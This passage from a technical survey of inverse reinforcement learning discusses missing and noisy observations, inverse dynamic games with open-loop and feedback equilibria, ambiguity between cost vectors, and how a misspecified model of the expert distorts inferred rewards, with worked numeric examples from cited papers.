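The sum includes paths of every length, so it doesn't account for how long the gap lasted. In the regulator, that would discard the gap's length, which distinguishes q = 1 from q = 5. Repeated visits cause another problem, because π(s) is strictly the expected number of visits to s. If every driver reaches a certain road link and half of them return to it after each visit, π is 2 there, which can't be a probability.

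*Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (Suresh and Doshi, 2021) objects that the approach requires a process without cycles, which is hard to satisfy in practice. This is too strong for the equations that give the policy, which also have a unique solution with cycles if the reward for every step is negative enough. But the objection is correct for π, which equals the probability of reaching a state only if the expert never returns to it.

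Mai and colleagues tested the method on 1,832 taxi trips through a network of 7,288 road links. The reward had four features, covering left turns, U-turns, travel time and whether links connect. With complete data, all four learned weights were negative, so every loop lowered the reward and repeated visits should have been rare. Each likelihood calculation took 1.5 seconds by solving linear equations and 96 seconds by the usual iterative method.

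The experiment created gaps by deleting a run of consecutive links from each trip, always keeping the first and last. The missing probability set the expected share of intermediate links deleted. The experiment compared summing over paths with using only the connected pieces and with two versions of EM, one listing paths up to a depth of 5 and the other up to 8. Repeating the comparison with ten random sets of deletions showed how much the results varied.

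Below a missing probability of 0.4, the methods performed about equally well. One likely reason is that the reward had only four weights, so the remaining links still provided plenty of evidence. Performance might have dropped sooner if the reward had a separate weight for each link. At a missing probability near 0.9, summing over paths was clearly better than the other methods, and its results varied less between sets of deletions.

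EM was then worse than ignoring the gaps. It left out any gap that its search couldn't bridge, and for the others it considered only the shorter paths. Mai and colleagues attribute the poor result to this incomplete list of paths. Omitting longer paths probably also makes drivers seem to prefer more direct routes than they do. An analyst who can't adequately list the possible paths across the gaps may therefore do better to use only the connected pieces.

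Each learned reward was scored by the log-likelihood it gave to the complete versions of the same trips. This score measures how well the reward explains the deleted choices, but it doesn't test new starting states, because every trip had the same origin and destination as in training.

### Gaps and noise in one likelihood

The taxi experiment deleted links without adding errors to the others. Suresh and Doshi handle both defects with marginal maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. The method needs a prior distribution for the reward weights and a sensor model O(s, a, o), which gives the probability of reading o when the expert is in state s and takes action a. It chooses the weights θ that maximise

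P(θ) × Π Σ P(τ; θ) × Π O(s, a, o).

The middle product is over the recorded runs, the sum is over every true trajectory τ that could lie behind a run, and the last product is over the visible time steps. Trajectories that agree with a reliable reading count for more in the sum. Unreliable readings have less influence, and missing ones have none. To keep the sum manageable, the method searches forwards and backwards from the edges of each gap for plausible hidden readings. It then improves the weights by gradient ascent.

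In a simulated 4 × 4 grid, a drone watched a fugitive sometimes hidden by trees. Suresh and Doshi hid between 10% and 40% of the record and, in separate tests, varied the sensor noise from 20% to 45%. They compared their method, marginal MAP, with a version of EM that used the same sensor model. Marginal MAP had a much lower inverse learning error, and its error grew more slowly as the data got worse. EM was slightly faster on this small problem.

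They also recorded 12 demonstrations of a person sorting onions on a conveyor belt. People walking past the camera hid an average of four states per demonstration, and about 30% of the readings were wrong. One blocked frame hid whether the sorter was putting the onion in the bin or back on the belt, which is the most important choice in this task. A robot then used each learned policy to sort 50 fake onions.

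| Method | Blemished, in bin | Good, in bin | Good, left on belt | Blemished, left on belt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal MAP | 23 | 2 | 18 | 7 | 0.92 | 0.767 |
| EM | 16 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 0.615 | 0.64 |

Precision is the share of binned onions that were blemished, and recall is the share of blemished onions that were binned. The marginal MAP policy put 41 of the 50 onions in the right place, compared with 31 for EM, but its test included 30 blemished onions and EM's only 25. Only one learned policy was tested per method, so the results don't show how much performance would vary with other demonstrations. Part of marginal MAP's advantage may come from the prior, which the EM baseline lacked.

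### Gaps that depend on the expert's state

Trees and tunnels hide the expert only in certain places, so a gap they cause is evidence of where the expert was. The same isn't true of a gap caused by someone walking past the camera, which can happen at any moment.

Suppose the satellite signal fails in the tunnel and nowhere else. Of the 100 trips, the analyst has 30 complete records, all of bridge crossings, and 70 with gaps. The connected pieces include no tunnel crossings, so the tunnel appears unused. EM leads to the same error if the gaps are treated as random. Starting from a tunnel share of 50%, it assigns 35 of the 70 missing crossings to the tunnel, which lowers the estimate to 35%. The next round gives 24.5%, and the estimate keeps falling towards zero. Summing over paths doesn't help either, because a driver who enters the area reaches the other side with probability 1 by one route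 or the other, so the estimate depends only on the 30 bridge trips.

Analysts can correct this error by multiplying the probability of each completion by the probability that it would have produced the gap. This factor is 1 for the tunnel and 0 for the bridge, so all 70 gaps count as tunnel trips and the estimate is correct. When gaps are random, the factor is the same for every completion, so omitting it doesn't change the result. If a camera misses the expert only in known states, the factor excludes completions that pass through visible states during the gap.

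The same bias affects the regulator if the expert's moves vary. Under the maximum-entropy model with σ = 0.1, a cart that starts at 1 lands at 0.382 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.14. If the camera records only positions above 0.3, it misses the 28% of landings that follow the largest moves. The recorded landings average 0.446, which gives estimates of k = 0.554 and q = 0.69. More runs would not remove this error, but an analyst who knows the camera's limit can treat each missing reading as a position of 0.3 or less.

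Some of what happens in a permanently hidden area remains unknown even when the analyst models the gaps correctly. Suppose the tunnel has two lanes that split inside and rejoin before the exit. If the bridge has reward 0, the share of tunnel trips determines only the sum exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) = 2.33, where r₁ and r₂ are the lane rewards. Rewards of 0.15 for each lane fit, and so do 0.74 and −1.46. A driver who starts in the tunnel just before the split has a 50% chance of taking lane 1 under the first pair and a 90% chance under the second. The analyst can't tell which pair is right by recording more trips between the visible ends, and needs either a camera in the tunnel or a reason to assume that the same features explain choices inside and outside it.

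Analysts can also create gaps of this kind. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2021) considers cameras that pick up other people and objects as well as the expert. Accepting only clear readings removes many false ones but leaves more time steps with no reading. If the expert is harder to identify in some places, those places will have more gaps.

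Their model instead keeps doubtful readings and estimates the probability that each came from the expert. It can also learn to use indirect evidence, such as the reflection of a hidden object in a robot's chrome plating. In a simulated 5 × 5 grid with up to 13 other sources of readings, the model did nearly as well as a method that knew the expert's exact path, as long as it had reasonable information about where each reading came from.

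Often nobody knows why a reading is missing. In the earlier record of 21 tunnel trips, 9 bridge trips and 70 gaps, the tunnel's share of trips is 70% if the gaps are random, 91% if the signal fails only in the tunnel, and 21% if it fails only on the bridge. The record fits all three explanations, so the implied reward difference between tunnel and bridge ranges from −1.32 to 2.31. An analyst can narrow this range by driving both routes and noting where the signal fails.

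*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to measure this kind of uncertainty by estimating how much the missing information could matter. Its method gives each trajectory one hidden factor that represents all the missing information relevant to it, and infers a reward that takes this factor into account, without trying to reconstruct the missing observations. A small estimate supports greater confidence in later analyses, but if the estimate is large, there is reason to collect better data or treat those analyses with caution.

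A single factor per trajectory is a simplification, and the paper explicitly does not assume that the real missing information is constant. Such a factor could easily represent a driver who is in a hurry for the whole trip. It seems less suited to a signal that fails halfway through, where the missing information is one particular choice.

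## What happens when noise, hidden variables and gaps occur together?

A camera on a moving car can produce all these defects at once. It measures the positions of other cars with some error, may not measure their speeds, and records nothing while a lorry blocks the view. Drivers' objectives are also harder to infer because each driver's best action depends on what the others do. In an inverse game, researchers infer the objectives of several interacting agents, called players, from their joint behaviour. Experiments on inverse games have combined noise, hidden speeds and gaps, and have tested the inferred objectives from new starting states.

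### Open-loop and feedback play

With several players, a Nash equilibrium replaces the single expert's optimum, meaning that no player can lower its cost by changing only its own behaviour. The players' objectives may conflict, so the outcome may not be the best one for the group.

The two common versions differ in what the players know when they act. In open-loop play, each player sees only the starting state and commits to a full sequence of actions. In feedback play, each player follows a rule that gives an action for every state at every step, and so reacts to what the others have done.

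For a single expert with exact dynamics and a fixed finishing time, the best plan and the best rule produce the same run. With several players, they can produce different runs even if nothing unexpected happens. Li and colleagues show this with a leader who wants to bring a follower to the origin, while the follower wants to catch the leader. In a one-dimensional version, the leader is at position a and the follower at b. Each makes two moves and pays for the positions that each move reaches:

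leader's cost: b² + (own move)²

follower's cost: (b − a)² + (own move)²

Suppose the leader and follower both start at 1. In open-loop play, the leader takes the follower's moves as fixed. It can't change b, so it stays put to save effort. The follower has already caught the leader, so it stays put too.

We can solve feedback play by working backwards. On the last move, the leader has no reason to move, and the follower goes halfway to the leader, to (a + b)/2. On the first move, the leader gains by moving towards 0, because the follower will then move towards it.

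| Play | Leader after move 1 | Follower after move 1 | Follower after move 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feedback | 0.643 | 0.786 | 0.714 |

The leader's total cost is 2 in open-loop play and 1.26 in feedback play.

A feedback equilibrium must also remain an equilibrium from every later state, including states the players did not expect to reach. This property is called strong time consistency. Suppose a gust blows the leader to 0 after the first move. The feedback follower still applies its rule and goes halfway to the leader's new position. The open-loop follower stays at 1 as planned, so its cost for that step is 1, although going halfway would have reduced it to 0.5. Its plan still counts as part of an open-loop equilibrium, because that definition only requires an equilibrium from the starting state.

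### Estimating the run and the objectives together

Open-loop equilibria are easier to compute, because the analyst can write down each player's optimality equations for the whole run and solve them together. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, use these equations as constraints. They look for cost weights θ, states x and actions u that minimise

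Σ ‖y_t − h(x_t)‖²

while obeying the dynamics and satisfying every player's optimality equations under θ. Here y_t is the reading at step t, and h(x_t) is what an exact sensor would have read. The method extends to games the remedy of estimating the clean run along with the objective.

The equations multiply unknown weights by unknown states, so the problem is not convex and a solver can stop at a local solution. Peters and colleagues start the solver from a smoothed run that fits the readings and obeys the dynamics but ignores the players' objectives. Their baseline keeps this run fixed and chooses the weights that come closest to satisfying the optimality equations on it.

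In the first simulated test, two cars had to reach goals on opposite sides without colliding. Each driver's objective had five weighted penalties, for distance from the goal near the end of the run, closeness to the other car, speed, turning and acceleration. Peters and colleagues made 40 noisy recordings at each of 22 noise levels, and each estimate used a single 25-second run. They repeated the test with both cars' speeds hidden.

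With exact recordings, both methods recovered the weights, even when the speeds were hidden. Noise quickly made the baseline less accurate, especially when the speeds were hidden. In 104 of the 880 recordings with all variables measured, and in 218 with the speeds hidden, the baseline's weights produced a game that the solver could not solve, which never happened with the joint method.

In this test, noise and hidden speeds made each other's effects worse. Two exact positions one second apart give the speed between them, so hiding the speed does no harm. But if each position has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, a speed calculated from two of them has an error of about 0.14, and an acceleration calculated from three has an error of about 0.24. Smoothing reduces these errors by using more readings. The joint method also assumes that the drivers are in equilibrium, which rules out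 many runs that would fit the readings.

These results do not test new starting states, because the true run and the run produced by the inferred weights both begin where the demonstration began. The 2021 paper calls the distance between the two runs a prediction error. The journal version, *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023), calls it reconstruction error, which is a more accurate name.

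The journal version adds a test of recordings that stop early. The methods received only the first 5 to 15 of 25 steps and predicted the next 10. With 5 steps, the joint method predicted better than the baseline did with 15. In one run, a driver turned left early to avoid a car they would meet later. The joint method included the unrecorded future in its equations, so a modest dislike of being close to other cars could explain the turn. The baseline treated the game as ending with the recording, so only an extreme dislike of closeness could explain the turn, and it predicted that the cars would race away from each other.

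Some of the joint method's advantage may come from this assumption in the baseline. For a single expert, adding an unknown costate at the end of the recording accounts for what happens afterwards. A baseline with this correction would have been a stronger comparison.

Peters and colleagues also tested both methods on a highway with five cars. Hiding the speeds barely changed the baseline's error in the weights but made its reconstructed runs much worse, because some weights affect the cars' movements more than others. The joint method did well on both measures. In all these tests, the simulated drivers followed the open-loop equilibrium that both methods assume.

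### Two cars, three defects and new starts

Li and colleagues assume feedback play instead. Their method also looks for a run close to the readings, but it describes the whole run by the weights θ and the initial state x₁. Solving the game from x₁ under θ gives a trajectory x̂, and the method maximises the probability of the readings given that trajectory. With normally distributed noise, this means minimising

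L(θ, x₁) = Σ ‖y_t − h(x̂_t)‖², summed over the recorded steps only.

This formula handles all three defects. The squared distance allows for noise, h leaves out the hidden variables, and the sum skips the gap. Each choice of θ and x₁ generates the missing steps, so the method doesn't need to list possible ways of filling the gap.

Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Solve the game with the current θ and x₁.
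2. Change x₁ in the direction that reduces L.
3. Solve the game again from the new x₁.
4. Change θ in the direction that reduces L.

The algorithm stops when θ barely changes or after a set number of rounds. It solves a nonlinear game by repeatedly approximating it with a linear-quadratic game near the current trajectory. The approximation depends on θ, which makes the exact gradient hard to compute, so Li and colleagues treat the approximation as fixed when they calculate which way to adjust θ. In their tests, L fell steadily on average. This is encouraging, but the algorithm chooses step sizes that reduce L, so a steady fall does not show that it finds the best solution.

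In the main test, a leading car wants to guide a following car into a target lane. Each car's state consists of two position coordinates, a heading and a speed, and its actions are turning and accelerating. The costs at each step are:

leader: w₁ (own lateral position)² + w₂ (follower's lateral position − target)² + (own actions)²

follower: w₃ (lateral distance to leader)² + w₄ (speed − 1)² + (own actions)²

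The true weights are 0, 8, 4 and 4, so the leader's objective depends only on where the follower goes and on the leader's own effort. The incomplete recordings omit the speeds and steps 11 to 19, which leaves 186 of the 320 numbers for estimating four weights and eight components of the initial state. There are still many more readings than unknowns, which may help explain why the method works with so much missing data.

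The ten noise levels range from 0.004 to 0.04. Li and colleagues call them standard deviations in one place and variances in another. A typical error at the highest level is therefore 0.04 if they are standard deviations or 0.2 if they are variances, compared with an initial lateral distance of 1 between the cars.

They compared their method with the open-loop method of Peters and colleagues on three measures:

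- **Fit.** As noise increased, the distance between the fitted run and the noisy readings grew. Some growth is inevitable, because even the true run would be further from noisier readings.
- **Recovery.** The feedback method's run was closer to the true run than the baseline's.
- **New starts.** The feedback method's predictions from randomly chosen starting states were also closer to what the true costs would produce.

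The feedback method kept its advantage both in recovery and from new starting states when the recordings were incomplete. Li and colleagues plot the results as curves and give no table of errors, so the test shows how the methods rank but not precisely how much they differ. They don't say how far the new starting states were from the demonstrated one. They warn that the inferred costs may get worse when high noise is combined with missing data.

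A second test added a third car, which the follower had to avoid. The state had 12 components, the run lasted 30 steps, and the incomplete recordings again lacked all speeds and steps 11 to 19. The follower's cost now included −½ log(squared distance to the third car), which makes the problem nonconvex. This caused numerical problems for the baseline, so Li and colleagues added a small penalty on large weights. The feedback method again did better than the baseline on recovery and on new starting states.

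The paper concludes that its method can infer nonconvex costs. But the method was given the factor of ½ on the logarithm, which is the nonconvex collision-avoidance term, and had to infer only the five weights on squared terms. The test therefore shows that the method can infer the other weights when the nonconvex term is known, but not that it can infer how strongly a driver avoids collisions.

### A comparison that favours the feedback method

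The simulated drivers in both tests followed a feedback equilibrium, which the feedback method assumes and the baseline does not. The two-car test is especially hard for the baseline because, as in the one-dimensional example, an open-loop leader takes the follower's actions as fixed and so cannot influence the follower's lane. The weight w₂ then has no effect on behaviour, although the term it weights is the only one in the leader's true objective apart from effort.

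The starting state makes this worse. The leader begins in the target lane, at lateral position 0, and points straight ahead. An open-loop leader with non-negative weights keeps driving straight, whatever the values of those weights. A feedback leader has a reason to steer past the target lane, because this draws the follower over faster. In the one-dimensional game with the leader at 0 and the follower at 1, the feedback leader first moves to −0.071, while the open-loop leader stays at 0.

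Some of the baseline's error would therefore remain even with exact and complete recordings. The comparison shows that the right model of the players does better than the wrong one in a game where the difference matters, but we can't tell from it how much of the advantage comes from handling noise or gaps better. Running both methods on open-loop drivers would show whether the feedback method loses its advantage when its assumption is wrong. Nobody knows in advance which assumption fits human drivers better.

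The results for the feedback method on its own still show that an objective inferred from one noisy, incomplete run can predict behaviour from other starting states when the dynamics, the terms of the cost and the type of equilibrium are all known.

### Different costs, the same trajectories

All three of Li and colleagues' measures compare trajectories, but accurate trajectories do not guarantee accurate costs. Li and colleagues prove this with a game in which two different cost vectors produce the same trajectory from every starting state.

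Two players push the regulator's cart, so its next position is x + u₁ + u₂. They each make two moves and pay for the position that each move reaches. Player 1's cost is q₁x² + u₁² and player 2's is q₂x² + 2u₂², so effort costs player 2 twice as much. Solving the feedback game from x = 1 gives:

| Weights (q₁, q₂) | Player 1's moves | Player 2's moves | Cart's positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.449, −0.136 | −0.211, −0.068 | 0.340, 0.136 |
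| (½, 2) | −0.211, −0.068 | −0.449, −0.136 | 0.340, 0.136 |

With weights (1, 1), player 1 cares about position as much as effort, and player 2 cares about position half as much as effort. The second cost vector, (½, 2), swaps these preferences. The cart moves by the sum of the two pushes, so its path is the same under both vectors.

Fixing the scale of the weights does not remove this ambiguity, because neither vector is a multiple of the other. Both solutions are also isolated, meaning that no other weights nearby fit exactly, so a gradient method may settle on either one depending on where it starts. Li and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for the first vector and 4.25 for the second. The penalty therefore favours the first, which is correct in their example. If the true weights were (½, 2), it would favour the wrong vector.

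Either weight vector correctly predicts the cart's path from a new start, as long as both players stay. But an analyst who reads the weights as intentions could get wrong which player is more concerned. The wrong vector would also mispredict player 1's behaviour if player 2 left. Player 1's first move from x = 1 would then be −0.6 with q₁ = 1 but −0.45 with q₁ = ½.

Recording how hard each agent pushed would resolve this ambiguity. On the road, each car's path shows its own actions, so this swap would be noticed. Other ambiguities might not be, and Li and colleagues leave the conditions for exact recovery to future work. They say the costs inferred in the three-car test reflect the drivers' true intentions, but the trajectory errors alone cannot establish that.

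### A distribution instead of one answer

Another response to ambiguity is to report several plausible objectives with their probabilities. In *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a single best estimate can make a robot overconfident. Suppose 30% of drivers at a junction turn left and the rest go straight, and an arriving car's movement so far is 1.1 times as probable if the driver is going straight as if the driver is turning left. The maximum-likelihood answer is "straight", but Bayes' rule still gives a 28% chance of a left turn, which is a good reason for the robot to wait.

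The method trains a neural network called a variational autoencoder to turn observations into a probability distribution over the other players' objectives. During training, a game solver converts sampled objectives into trajectories, and the network learns to make these match recorded interactions. The training data do not need to include the true objectives. Once trained, the network can sample likely objectives without solving a game each time, which makes it fast enough to use while driving.

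The network can also use camera images, so a turn signal can help it infer a driver's plan before the car's movement reveals it. Jain and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator. They report better inference than maximum likelihood, safer driving without a loss of efficiency, and less uncertainty with images when trajectories were missing or uninformative. But the probabilities depend partly on the training data. If far more drivers turn left at a new junction than in that data, the method may be confident and wrong there.

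In *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games*, Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche (2026) study two players in a feedback game with no end time. They write each player's cost and value function (the total future cost from each state) as weighted sums of known features, which makes the optimality conditions linear in the weights. After every measurement, they update a probability distribution over the weights. If the prior distribution and the errors in the optimality conditions are normal, the updated distribution is also normal, and they can compute it with a short formula without storing past data.

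To make a forecast, Bianchin and colleagues sample weights from this distribution, simulate a run for each sample, and find upper and lower limits that contain all the runs. They prove how many samples are needed for the limits to be reliable. For a system with two state components and a forecast of ten steps, about 550 runs give 95% confidence that at most 10% of further simulated runs would leave the limits. The guarantee covers only runs simulated from the inferred distribution, so if that distribution is wrong, a real player may leave the limits much more often.

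Noise could cause such an error. The method's update treats the measured features as exact, so errors in the recorded states could bias it, as they bias other methods that minimise violations of the optimality conditions. The method also needs the full state, its rate of change and both players' actions, so it doesn't address hidden speeds. Bianchin and colleagues report accurate predictions in linear-quadratic and nonlinear tests of shared control, where two players steer one system.

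Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, also assume feedback play but allow for players who optimise imperfectly. They train a network on past trajectories and maps to infer cost weights with a maximum-entropy model. They report better inference and planning than existing methods in simulations and robot experiments, which included merging and exchanging positions. Their likelihood assumes a complete record of states and actions, so it doesn't cover the combination of defects in the platooning test.

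### When players misjudge one another

So far, the players have known one another's objectives, and only the analyst has had to infer them. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, each player has its own objective and a possibly mistaken estimate of everyone else's. Each player solves the game it believes it is in, then carries out its own part of the solution. With two players, the analyst has to infer four objectives instead of two, because each player has a true objective and an estimate of the other's.

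Suppose the shared cart has one move left, the true weights are (1, 1), and each player wrongly believes that the other doesn't care where the cart ends up. From x = 1, player 1 moves −0.5 and player 2 moves −0.333, so the cart goes to 0.167. An analyst who assumes that the players know each other's objectives can fit these moves exactly with weights of (3, 4). Those weights also correctly predict the moves from every new start, provided that the players keep their mistaken beliefs. Once the players learn each other's true objectives, the cart will go from 1 to 0.4, but the analyst will still predict 0.167.

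Khan and colleagues tested their method on two simulated cars on a two-lane road. In 64 simulations that varied the drivers' beliefs, accurate beliefs led to safe lane changes, while large errors often led to deadlock, with each driver waiting for the other. A method that assumes accurate beliefs could infer from this deadlock that both drivers wanted to stay in their lanes.

The new method recovered one driver's mistaken belief once that driver began to change lanes. It did not fully recover the other driver's belief, because the cars had separated and the belief no longer affected how they drove. Early in the run, it also found a false explanation, that each driver thought the other was heading for the middle of the road. Khan and colleagues prove that the inference problem is nonconvex even for linear-quadratic games, so false solutions like this are expected.

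In linear-quadratic tests where the players' beliefs differed greatly, the method fitted the data better than one that assumes accurate beliefs. This is weak evidence on its own, because the more general model includes the simpler one as a special case, so its best solution can never fit worse. Predicting behaviour from new starting states would be a stricter test, but only if the experimenter controls what the players believe, because a driver who meets a different car may keep the same objective but form a new belief about the other driver.

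## What if the assumed model of the expert is wrong?

In the last example, an analyst with the wrong model of two players' beliefs could still fit their moves exactly by choosing the wrong weights. The same can happen with a single expert. Inference adjusts the objective until the assumed model reproduces the recorded actions, so if the model leaves out something about the expert, the inferred objective changes to compensate.

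Suppose the regulator's expert has q = 1 but makes only 80% of the optimal move from every position. Its gain is then k = 0.8 × 0.618 = 0.494. An analyst who assumes an optimal expert computes q = 0.494² / (1 − 0.494) = 0.48, and concludes that the expert gives the mark about half as much weight as it really does. The analyst's model still fits the demonstrations perfectly and predicts the expert's move exactly from any new start, because the gain is the same everywhere. From −3, for example, the model predicts a move of 1.483, which is the move the expert makes.

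Suppose the objective is to minimise q x² + r u², where r was 1 during the demonstrations. The mistake shows up when r, the penalty on action, changes. The table gives the first move as a fraction of the distance to the target.

| Price r | Optimal move, q = 1 | Expert's move | Prediction with q = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.390 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.494 | 0.494 |
| 0.25 | 0.828 | 0.663 | 0.727 |
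| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.792 | 0.980 |

When the penalty for moving is almost zero, the analyst expects the cart to cover 98% of the distance in one step, but the expert still covers only 79%.

A new starting state can also expose a wrong model of the expert, even if the weights in the objective stay the same. Suppose the expert is weak only when pushing left, so it makes 80% of the optimal move from the right of the mark and all of it from the left. If all the demonstrations begin on the right, they look the same as before, and q = 0.48 fits them perfectly. But from −3 the expert moves 1.854, while the analyst still predicts 1.483.

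Estimating the expert's skill along with q does not solve the problem. The record gives only one number, k = 0.494, which fits an expert with q = 1 and 80% skill, one with q = 0.48 and full skill, or one with q = 3.86 and 60% skill. Skalse and Abate describe a more general result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. If an algorithm learns the reward and the model of the expert together from one set of data, and is biased towards simple explanations, some wrong solutions will always fit the data. For the regulator, a second set of demonstrations at a different price would determine both q and the expert's skill, provided that the skill stayed the same.

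### How much error the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which wrong assumptions are harmless. They define a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. Let f be the analyst's model and g the process that really produces the expert's behaviour. If the true reward is R, the analyst sees the policy g(R) and settles on a reward R̂ for which

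f(R̂) = g(R).

The model f is robust to g if R̂ is always equivalent to R. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f can produce every policy g produces, and that inference with f would recover an equivalent reward if f were correct. Two rewards are equivalent in the weak sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in the strong sense if they rank all policies the same way.

The results cover exact optimisers, the softmax experts of earlier sections (who maximise causal entropy) and Boltzmann-rational experts. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/σ), where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

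| Analyst's model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the expert sometimes tries every action and chooses the best ones most often | Only a wrong σ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong σ |

The first entry follows from assuming exact optimality, which means the analyst takes the expert's actions to be optimal. If they aren't, the inferred reward makes the wrong actions optimal. With the 80% expert, for example, a robot that optimised q = 0.48 would copy the expert's weak moves, and its true cost would be 3.3% higher than necessary.

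Assuming Boltzmann rationality works better because it allows for mistakes, but it can still lead to the wrong reward. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and the expert takes the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. This expert is not Boltzmann-rational, because they make the small mistake as often as the large one. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality would still identify the best action but would infer that the other two are equally good. If the best action became unavailable, a robot using the inferred reward would have no reason to choose the action worth 0.9 over the one worth 0.

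These results concern whether the analyst finds the right objective, not whether the analyst predicts the expert's behaviour. In the example, solving again with the analyst's model gives exactly the observed 60%, 20% and 20%.

### Small errors can still matter

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor need not lead to a nearly correct ranking of policies, although the 2022 paper assumed it would. Instead of testing whether the inferred and true rewards are equivalent, they measure the STARC distance between them, which is at most 1 and is described in the section on testing. A model is ε-robust if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one.

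Their main negative result concerns experts who behave almost exactly as the model predicts. If the model's policy changes continuously with the reward, as in Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, then no limit on the difference between real and predicted behaviour, however small, guarantees a STARC distance below 1 between the inferred and true rewards.

This happens because the expert can be nearly indifferent between two actions. Suppose going left is worth 0.01 more than going right. With σ = 1, the model predicts that the expert goes left 50.25% of the time. If a small departure from the model lowers this to 49.75%, the analyst infers the opposite preference, and the STARC distance between the two rewards is 1. Requiring rewards to have a fixed size doesn't help, because nearly all of that size can come from shaping.

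In the example, both rewards predict that the expert goes left about half the time, so the result is less serious for predicting behaviour than the large distance suggests. The distance is large because STARC compares only the direction of a preference, not its strength.

A wrong discount factor causes a different problem, because it can leave false penalties in the inferred reward. Suppose the analyst assumes 0.90 and the expert uses 0.91. Under the analyst's model, adding 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward doesn't change the predicted behaviour, so the data cannot rule out a potential Φ of 1,000 at one state. Under the expert's discount, the harmless addition is 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The difference of 0.01, multiplied by 1,000, leaves a false penalty of 10 for every entry into that state. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discounts differ at all, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed, unless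 actions have no effect on what happens next. The same is true if the assumed dynamics are slightly wrong.

If the analyst solves the problem again with the wrong discount of 0.90, the false penalty does no harm because the two errors cancel. The same happened with the wrong planning horizon in the section on testing.

The proof also requires a very flexible reward. In the regulator, q is the only unknown, so the reward cannot include a huge potential. An expert with q = 1 and a discount of 0.9 has k = 0.588, and an analyst who assumes no discounting infers q = 0.84, a moderate error. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the reward could remove some of their negative results, but only if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

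### Missing and irrelevant cost features

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features creates a risk that the expert cares about something not on the list. In the section on linear systems, one run from (1, 1) was enough to predict two side-by-side regulators everywhere, because the analyst knew that the cost had no cross term. Suppose that this knowledge is wrong, and the expert also wants the carts close together:

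x₁² + x₂² + (x₁ − x₂)² + u₁² + u₂².

On a run from (1, 1), the carts stay level, so the extra term is always zero and the analyst fits the run perfectly with weights of 1 on x₁² and x₂². From (1, −1), those weights predict moves of −0.618 and 0.618, but the expert moves −0.791 and 0.791 to bring the carts together sooner.

A demonstration from (1, 0) would have revealed the problem. From there, the expert moves the second cart 0.087 off its mark, towards the first, which no pair of separate weights can explain. *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* tests for this kind of misfit by measuring the distance from a recorded run to the nearest run that is optimal for some weighted combination of the features. A large distance invalidates the list of features, but a small one is weaker evidence that the list is complete, since the run from (1, 1) has a distance of zero even though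 a feature is missing. The recovery matrix of Jin, Kulić and colleagues, described in the section on missing data, can also fail to reveal a missing feature, because its rank depends on the recorded run.

Unnecessary features get a weight of zero when the data are exact and the runs are varied enough. Noise can give them a small weight that hardly matters near the demonstrations but matters more elsewhere. In the regulator, a false weight of 0.1 on x⁴ raises the position penalty by 10% at x = 1 and by 90% at x = 3.

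Features that tend to rise and fall together are also hard to tell apart. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, found this in a simulated reaching task. A two-joint arm moved from one fixed posture to one target in 1.2 seconds. Its cost function was a weighted sum of five terms: joint velocity, joint torque, hand velocity, joint jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) and changes in torque. They added noise of between 0.1° and 10° to the recorded angles, at 11 levels for each joint, and inferred the weights from a single run each time.

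Their method estimates the clean run and the weights together, with the optimality equations as constraints. It took 0.55 seconds on average, compared with 8.24 for a standard method that re-solves the control problem for every set of weights it tries. The error in the joint angles grew in proportion to the noise, while the weights were badly wrong at only a few noise levels. In some of these cases the trajectory still matched well, which they attribute to correlated features such as joint velocity and jerk.

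In the median case, the noise was about 2.5° at one joint and 0.1° at the other, and the reported angle error was 2.37°. A fit to 120 time steps with only five weights should average out much of the noise, so this error may be measured from the noisy recording instead of the true run. The paper's notation allows either reading.

The experiment also tested only the effect of noise. The simulated expert was optimal, all five of its cost terms were on the analyst's list, and the starting posture never changed. Bečanović and colleagues point out that many studies infer weights by minimising violations of the optimality equations, but few solve the control problem again with those weights to see whether they reproduce the movement. Without that step, researchers are unlikely to notice that the model or the feature list is wrong.

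### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

When several people demonstrate a task, their differences contain information about their mistakes. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use this information in a method called IRLEED. If the true reward weights are θ, demonstrator i acts on θ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a personal bias. A second number, βᵢ, measures how consistently the demonstrator chooses the actions that seem best:

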